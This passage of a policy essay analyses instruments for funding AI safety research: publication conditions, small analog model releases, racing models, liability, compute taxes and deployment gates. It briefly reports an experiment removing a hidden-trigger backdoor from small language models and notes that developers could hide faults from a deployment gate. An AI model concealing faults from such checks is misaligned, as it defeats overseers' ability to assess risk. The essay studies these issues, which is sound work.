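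Several clauses favour openness. Researchers may spend the grant on publishing and publicising their results, and they own what they produce. DSIT receives a permanent licence to use that material, including by publishing it, in support of other projects. A researcher who wanted to withhold a dangerous detail therefore couldn't rely on the agreement to keep it private. Two other clauses could restrict publication in unusual cases. Recipients must obey export-control law, and they may not disclose DSIT's confidential information, which might include some of what they develop jointly with its staff. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the agreement as typically not negotiable.

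The selection criteria for AISI's Alignment Project do not cover the effect a proposal could have on AI capabilities. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, which cover relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team. They mention risks only as part of technical and logistical feasibility. Applicants are expected to explain how they will share their findings.

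The question would have been relevant to at least one of the winners. AISI describes a project on ECD, a training method meant to make it easier to predict and influence how a model develops. The researchers will study whether they can steer training towards aligned solutions, and whether a change to the model's attention blocks, the parts that relate one word to another, can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If it can, other developers will want the change whether or not they care about alignment. A funder could ask the researchers to withhold it, but if the steering only works with the change in place, the published work on steering would be of little use.

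AISI is more guarded about its own research than about the research it funds. It says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

DSIT's agreement covers only the projects DSIT funds directly, and the department warns that terms may differ for other coalition members, which include the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The lack of a restrictive clause in DSIT's agreement is no evidence about their terms or those of other large funders, such as Coefficient Giving.

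### Which kinds of safety research leak

A funder that wants to apply publication conditions selectively needs to know which research is risky to publish. Bucknall and colleagues examined what a country might give away by working with a rival on four areas of safety research. Much of their analysis also applies to publication, which makes a result available to every rival at once.

| Area | What it could do for capability | What sensitive information it could reveal |
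|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Little, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Chip designs and data-centre security |
| Shared protocols | Very little, because they write down what everyone already knows | Very little, if they avoid national security topics |
| Research infrastructure | Some, because the same software and chips can serve capability research | Details of existing national systems, in some cases |
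| Evaluations | Some, through methods for getting the best performance out of a model | A good deal for cyberattacks, little for bias or false statements |

Evaluation research can also advance capabilities, even though measuring a model does not itself improve it. To learn the most harm a model could do, an evaluator has to find ways to draw out its full ability. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it.

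Bucknall and his co-authors also give an example in which safety knowledge could be separated from sensitive knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An auditing tool like Q may be similar, if it can find faults in a model without revealing how to train one. P can't be separated in this way, because its safety gain comes from the training method itself.

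These judgements describe whole fields, and they come from reasoning about each area rather than from counting what leaked in past collaborations. Two papers on evaluation can differ more from each other than the average papers of two fields do. A funder could use the table to decide which papers to read first, but would still need to read them.

### The case against restrictions

Safety claims need to be checked by people with no stake in them. If the Inverse Scaling Prize had shared its winning tasks only with vetted groups, funders might have relied for longer on results that mostly disappeared in a larger model. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about verification tools, which a rival could secretly sabotage during joint development. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The need for independent checks is a strong objection to secrecy,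 but a weaker one to a short delay or to giving outside checkers the full paper in confidence.

Reviewers are also bad at foreseeing uses. A reviewer of the early papers on human feedback would have had to predict ChatGPT to see how the work would be used. The NSA's reviewers, who also judged papers whose main uses lay ahead, knew far more about codes than most AI safety panels could know about the next generation of models. A panel may be better at spotting immediate dangers, such as working instructions for an attack.

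The most damaging objection is probably that the conditions bind the wrong people. Alignment Project grants mostly run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the recipients are largely outside the companies that train the most powerful models. A laboratory that wants to do a larger training run does not apply for a safety grant, and it already keeps its best methods secret for commercial reasons. Conditions on grants would add secrecy among academics, who were the most likely to share safety results. In one model of competing developers, full openness could even slow a race.

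Researchers can also refuse the money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his proposed work. He objected because he feared the agency would control what he could publish. Researchers with Adleman's reputation can usually find another funder, so strict conditions tend to drive away the people a funder most wants. Students need publications to get jobs, so restricted projects are even harder to staff. If a secrecy clause led the only capable team to turn down a grant for Q, society would lose 3 units of value to hide a tool that was safe to publish.

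Companies that develop AI have their own reasons to want independent researchers. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and argues that outside groups can do foundational work that does not share the large laboratories' assumptions. OpenAI's support is partly self-interested, since it can read published research for free, but its argument is sound. Outside researchers would find it hard to offer an alternative if they couldn't read each other's papers.

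This suggests that grant-funded work should be published by default, and that a funder should have to justify each exception.

### Making laboratories release small models

If companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, a government could require them to share some of it. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose that any laboratory releasing one of the most advanced models should also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the large model. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data, then refine it by having it imitate the large model. The laboratory would publish the analog under an open licence one to three months after deploying the large model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model for use on the large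 one.

Upadhyay and his co-authors estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of the cost of training an advanced model. An analog of a model with a trillion parameters could have up to 50 billion parameters and would cost more, but still very little compared with training an advanced model.

The proposal depends on whether safety methods carry over from small models to large ones. In the main experiment it cites, researchers took a model of half a billion parameters that misbehaved whenever its input contained a hidden trigger, and found an adjustment to its internal activity that stopped the misbehaviour. The same adjustment, translated for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, cut their misbehaviour from nearly 100 percent of cases to under 5 percent. Another study moved similar adjustments from models of 1 billion and 3 billion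 parameters to one of 8 billion. The results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, and an analog would have to stand in for a model 20 to 200 times its size. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that the largest models may behave in ways that never appear in small ones.

Upadhyay and colleagues present faster innovation as a benefit of the policy, but it could be a drawback for a funder trying to advance safety ahead of capability. The laboratory would have to publish training scripts or equivalent documentation along with the model, and competitors would read them too. The paper also argues that the analog is a good stand-in because compression loses less than 2 percent of a model's capability, yet that it would be too weak to compete with the original. These claims are in tension, because the closer the analog comes to the original, the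 more useful it is to safety researchers and to everyone else. Still, the requirement would apply to the companies that restrictions on grants miss, and it would give outsiders models on which to build and test tools like Q.

### A workable review procedure

A funder that pays for work like P needs a procedure for handling the occasional result that should not be public, and it should begin before anyone signs the grant. The researchers and the funder would list the kinds of detail they might withhold, such as training settings or methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and who would receive those details. If the list is empty, as it probably would be for Q, the grant would carry no condition. Agreeing on this in advance avoids the worst feature of the H5N1 dispute, in which people argued about access after the work was finished.

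A safety researcher, an engineer who has trained large models and a security specialist should read the paper and decide on its publication. None should work for a company that could profit from seeing the result early or from keeping it secret. The funder would appoint one, the researchers' institution another, and those two would choose the third.

**On what test.** The panel could withhold a detail only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

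1. Would the detail help a competent reader build a more dangerous system, or carry out an attack, much more easily than what is already public?
2. Could other people still use and check the safety result without it?
3. Do few enough people have the detail that withholding it would make a difference?

The first question keeps the panel from restricting what everyone already knows. The second is the separability test. If the NSA had asked the third, it would not have made its request to Xerox. If the answer to the second is no, the panel should normally allow full publication. It could withhold the whole paper only if it was confident that the capability part would do more harm in other laboratories than the safety part would prevent, as in the version of P where faster capability does 6 units of harm.

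The panel would have 30 days to decide whether to restrict publication. If it imposed no restriction in that time, the authors could publish. Any restriction would end after six months unless the panel renewed it with new reasons. The authors could release the undisputed parts immediately, with a note saying they had left something out. Two independent researchers would receive the full version in confidence so they could check the claims.

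Authors could appeal a restriction to a second panel, chosen in the same way as the first, which would also have 30 days to decide. The funder would have to justify the restriction, and the authors could publish if the panel tied or missed its deadline. An author who ignored a final decision would have to repay the grant. The funder would publish a yearly count of papers reviewed, restricted and released on appeal, so that researchers could see how often it restricted papers before deciding whether to apply.

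At American universities the panel's decision should be advisory, because the universities could lose their exemption from export rules if the panel had a right to block publication. Making the decision advisory weakens the procedure, but the NSA's experience suggests that many authors will cooperate with a reviewer who rarely objects.

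## How the instruments work together when developers compete

The laboratory in the example has so far chosen its projects without considering rivals. In reality, several companies are building advanced AI at once, and an instrument that works on a single developer may fail when several compete.

Suppose a second, identical laboratory can also carry out R, the larger training run, and that a laboratory with R takes customers worth 3 from one without it. R is now worth 9 to each laboratory, because it brings in new business worth 6 and either wins the other laboratory's customers or keeps its own. The ideal charge on harm adds 7 to the cost of R, which is no longer enough to stop it.

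| | Rival holds back | Rival carries out R |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory holds back | 0 | −3 |
| Laboratory carries out R | +2 | −1 |

The table shows what the laboratory earns from R after paying the charge. The laboratory does better with R whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both go ahead, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. The charge makes each laboratory pay for the danger it creates but not for the customers it takes from the other. To stop R, the rate would have to rise from 1 to about 1.29 per unit of harm.

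### How much faster a race might go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race with both of these features. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. A laboratory that finishes sooner has a better chance of leading the market, and the prize in the title is this commercial leadership, not money from a funder.

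| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

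The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them as a group. With no limit on delay, this rule comes close to a ban on capability research.

To see where the difference comes from, consider one more month of delay. It gives safety research more time, which lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period). Gan works out how large this reduction must be before a laboratory will accept the delay:

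- Under a common rule: *r*
- In a race: *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of leading the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the leader. The term *Nr* appears because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the reduction in danger must be three times as large to persuade it to wait. The other term is the market position a laboratory would lose by waiting.

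Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. For a racing laboratory, the cut must be about 8.3 points (0.75 + 7.5).

If each laboratory took into account all the danger its research created for the group but still competed for the market, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Charging each laboratory for the harm it causes the others would have roughly this effect. Reducing the probability further, to 6 percent, would also require removing the reward for arriving first.

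This is a working paper by one economist, and its numbers describe an assumed scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The contest for the market therefore looks powerful partly because Gan set its strength to match the assumed speed. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

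### One laboratory's restraint and the White House Accord

If one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's research share by itself, the other two slow down from 50 percent to 35 in Gan's model, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If market leadership were worth less, the rivals would instead respond to a little restraint by speeding up. A release standard that one company sets for itself is therefore a weak substitute for one that covers the industry, even if the company keeps to it.

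On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

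Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might still reduce risk by getting laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the laboratories would also raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent, since extra safety makes speed less dangerous. With a 25 percent safety share and a common limit on capability research, the probability of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

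The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. Auditors who found a dangerous fault could persuade a board to hold back a release, but the laboratories in Gan's model can't do that because each chooses one research share for the whole period.

### Why full publication slows the race in theory

In Gan's model, the three laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes every capability finding immediately, just as they do under a common rule. They then all work from the same knowledge, so none can win a market position by hurrying. Publication also corrects how each laboratory weighs danger against benefit. When a laboratory that does a third of the shared research speeds up, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and adds a third as much danger. It therefore weighs the two in the right proportion, as it would under a common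 rule.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that publishing P, the training method, spreads its capability gain to other laboratories and does more harm there. That calculation held the other laboratories' own research fixed. In Gan's model, laboratories do less research because they can no longer profit from being first. A funder that publishes the results of one grant spreads capability without slowing the companies' research, because the companies still keep their own findings secret.

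Companies also publish later and less completely than the theory assumes. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can read the findings too. To produce the predicted effect, a law would have to require every leading developer to disclose all its findings immediately, and companies would have strong reasons to resist it.

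### When restraint can sustain itself

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint because the developers in their model can watch and respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose a development speed from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

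A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is the rate of disaster once capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety. Whichever they are doing, neither gains by changing course alone.
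- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace with safety can last, but a permanent race cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *λ* is 0.9, the firms could end up in either situation, and both firms would prefer restraint.

These cutoffs suggest what taxes and subsidies could do. A flat tax on profits changes nothing, because it reduces the rewards of racing and of restraint by the same percentage. A tax that rises with capability could lower *α*. If it brought *α* down to 1.7, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.85, and a permanent race would no longer be stable. A subsidy that raised the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, which would also make a permanent race unstable.

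Entanglement weakens the subsidy because the cutoffs depend on the gap between the top speed of capability and the speed of safety, 1 − *g*. If the subsidised research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raised the top speed of capability from 1 to 1.1, the gap would still be 0.5 and the cutoffs would not move. In this model, a subsidy for work like P helps only if it speeds up safety by more than it speeds up capability.

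Restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival reacts. When *λ* is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

A deployment gate that holds back a finished model for months may lengthen the period in which rivals don't know about it, while the developer continues to train its next model. Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose the capabilities of their internal models. The White House Accord's audits could produce that information, but the companies don't have to publish the results.

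### What the other racing models imply for taxes and subsidies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Giving each firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the size of the market. In a small market, firms expect to gain from reaching their goal. Once the market passes a critical size, they race even though they expect to lose by racing, and the effect of extra resources on risk reverses.

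A compute subsidy gives firms more resources and a compute tax gives them fewer, so the same tax might reduce risk in one market and raise it in another. Like the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, this one doesn't support a compute tax as a general remedy for racing. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also consider mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit to restraint, and a cautious public developer. Each of these helps in some circumstances. Mergers would also reduce price competition, an effect the risk calculation leaves out.

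In a 2021 paper on incentives in AI races, Han, Pereira and colleagues found that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down, but can also hold back useful innovation through over-regulation. In several of their scenarios, rewarding developers who take precautions avoided that problem. Like a prize, such a reward works only if outsiders can verify the precautions.

### Where compute for safety research should come from

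A rule that sets aside more compute for safety research has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the compute comes from customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the research chips that become available to them when the takeoff period ends.

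Whether to take compute only from customers or also from capability research depends mostly on how much customers could use. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the takeoff period is over. If they couldn't use that much, some should come from capability research as well.

The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses. When research's share is above about 64 percent, taking some away causes so little delay that research should give up as much compute as customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

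Safety research also reduces risk more when more of it is done early. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, the laboratory can raise its safety share from 5 to about 15 percent throughout, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Shifting more of the same budget to the beginning cuts it to 51 percent, because early knowledge protects against all the dangers that follow.

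Gan tested 13 possibilities, which differ in matters such as how productive safety research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models, and found that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares in advance unless safety work also advances capability. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule makes catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points more likely than the best rule for whichever possibility is true. In the other three, the difference can reach 5.9 points in the main case.

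The loss arises because safety work that also advances capability harms customers less than the regulator assumed, so the rule could have required more of it. Learning whether this spillover exists would eliminate the loss of 5.9 points, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it. This is a good reason to pay for measuring capability externalities before setting a compute floor, though the comparison covers only constant shares and assumes the measurement is free and perfect.

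### What buyers will pay for

Competition can also encourage some kinds of safety work, because businesses don't want to buy models that embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents. They can train the chatbots on more safety data themselves or pay the provider to do it.

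The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider 10 and save five agencies 4 each, or 20 in total. If the provider could recover only 40 percent of the savings through higher fees, it would receive 8 and wouldn't make the improvement.

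Tsoy compares several remedies:

- A minimum standard for the provider or for the firms never reduces total safety investment in this model. If it is too strict, however, the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.
- Higher fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits, which may slow adoption.
- A subsidy for safety data works if it goes to whoever is doing the additional work. If the firms rely entirely on the provider's training, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

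This result on standards differs from Laufer and colleagues' finding that a weak standard for the specialist company could make the product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A regulator can't tell from either model alone which result would hold in a real market, so setting standards for both the provider and the firms would be safer.

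A tax on tokens could work against buyers' demand for safety. In Tsoy's model, firms produce less when the language model becomes more expensive to use, so they gain less from preventing accidents. Their investment in safety then falls or stays the same.

The model covers frequent, fairly small errors but not catastrophes, and it assumes regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Buyers' demand is therefore a reason to expect more work like P, but not like Q, the auditing tool.

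### Liability with a tax, and liability with a gate

Combining two useful instruments can make things worse. When the laboratory pays damages equal to half the harm it causes, it earns 4.5 on P, 0.5 on Q and 2.5 on R, so it carries out all three. Suppose the government adds a compute tax to stop R.

| Compute tax per unit, with liability at half of harm | Projects carried out | Social value |
|---|---|---|
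| Below about 0.17 | P, Q, R | 7 |
| From about 0.17 to 0.42 | P, R | 4 |
| From about 0.42 to 2.25 | P | 5 |

The tax eliminates Q long before it stops R. Q uses 3 units of compute and earns 0.5, so it becomes unprofitable at a tax of about 0.17 per unit, whereas R stays profitable up to about 0.42. At a tax of 0.3, society is as well off as it would be with no policy. Even a tax high enough to stop R leaves society with 5, less than the 7 it had from liability alone.

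The government could fix this combination by paying for Q separately. At a tax of 0.45, the laboratory would lose 0.85 on Q. If the government paid slightly more than that for finding planted faults, the laboratory would pursue Q again, and the tax on P alone would raise 0.9. Society would then get the full 8 from P and Q. Without liability, the tax would have to exceed 1 to stop R, and the payment for Q would then have to exceed 5.

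A deployment gate doesn't conflict with liability in this way, because it doesn't put a price on Q's compute. With a ceiling of 0 on added harm and no liability, the laboratory does only P. If the laboratory is also liable for half of the harm, Q earns 0.5, so it does both P and Q, and society gets 8. The regulator can also set the ceiling less precisely, since any ceiling from −6 to just under 1 now gives the best result, whereas the gate alone needed a ceiling below −1.

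Liability also helps where the gate doesn't apply. Under a ceiling of 1, the laboratory could skip Q by keeping R in-house, outside the gate's reach. With liability, it no longer gains by skipping Q, because Q saves at least as much as it costs. This benefit would disappear if passing the gate gave the developer a defence against lawsuits.

When there is a rival, the gate also works better with liability than a tax does. Competition raises the value of R from 6 to 9, so a tax combined with liability would have to exceed about 0.92 per unit instead of 0.42 to stop R. A ceiling of 0 stops R whatever its value, and because it stops the rival too, neither laboratory loses customers by obeying.

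Grants work well with liability when much of the benefit of research goes to competitors. If half the harm Q prevents would have come from other companies' systems, liability leaves the laboratory 0.75 short of covering its costs. A grant slightly above 0.75 would then be enough to make Q profitable; without liability, the grant would have to exceed 2. But when liability already makes Q profitable, a subsidy for everything labelled safety research only pays the laboratory for work it would have done anyway.

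### The instruments compared

The effects in the table are for one laboratory, with the rates and ceilings used in the earlier examples.

| Instrument | What someone must observe | Research label needed? | How developers can game it | Effect on P, Q and R | If only one country adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for safety research | What each project is for | Yes | Relabel planned work | Adds Q if Q qualifies, keeps P and R; value 7 | Still works, and others can use published results |
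| Minimum compute share for safety | How much compute goes to which work | Yes | Count P or R as safety research | Adds Q only if P doesn't count; value 4 or 7 | Developers may move training abroad |
| Prize for reducing harm | The safety of the result | No | Train for the test | Adds Q, keeps P and R; value 7 | Still works, and foreign teams can enter |
| Deployment gate | Expected harm before release | No | Hide faults, or keep the model in-house | Ceiling of 1 gives all three, value 7; ceiling of −2 gives P and Q, value 8 | Covers foreign models sold there, but not their use in-house abroad |
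| Liability | Harm that occurred and who caused it | No | Hide incidents, settle quietly or go bankrupt | All three at half of harm, value 7; P and Q at full harm, value 8 | Victims may be unable to collect from foreign firms |
| Compulsory insurance for the whole industry | Expected claims | No | Hide risks from the insurer | With liability at half of harm, gets Q funded even when rivals share the benefit, keeps P and R; value 7 | Leaves out disasters caused by uninsured foreign developers |
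| Compute tax | Amount of compute | No, unless safety work is exempt | Split training runs or move them | At 1.1 per unit, only P; value 5 | Training may move abroad |
| Grant with conditions on publication | What the project is for, and which details are dangerous to publish | Yes | Present capability work as safety work, or hold back useful results | A grant for Q adds Q, keeps P and R; value 7 | Still works, but foreign laboratories can read what researchers publish |

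The last column matters most for instruments meant to stop R. A country that funds Q benefits whatever other countries do. But if it stops its own laboratory from doing R while a foreign one goes ahead, it loses the business and still faces much of the danger.

People who want their country to race often describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with these payoffs: each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper rejects this view because the payoffs understate the catastrophes that racing makes more likely, which would hurt the winner too. It accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that no opponent is certain to, and that cooperation or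 deterrence can affect what the opponent does.

If that is right, a country has a reason to choose instruments that other countries could easily adopt. A gate on sales is easy to extend because a foreign developer must meet the standard to sell in a large market, and its own government loses little by adopting it too. A compute tax is harder to extend because countries that stay out can attract data centres from those that join.
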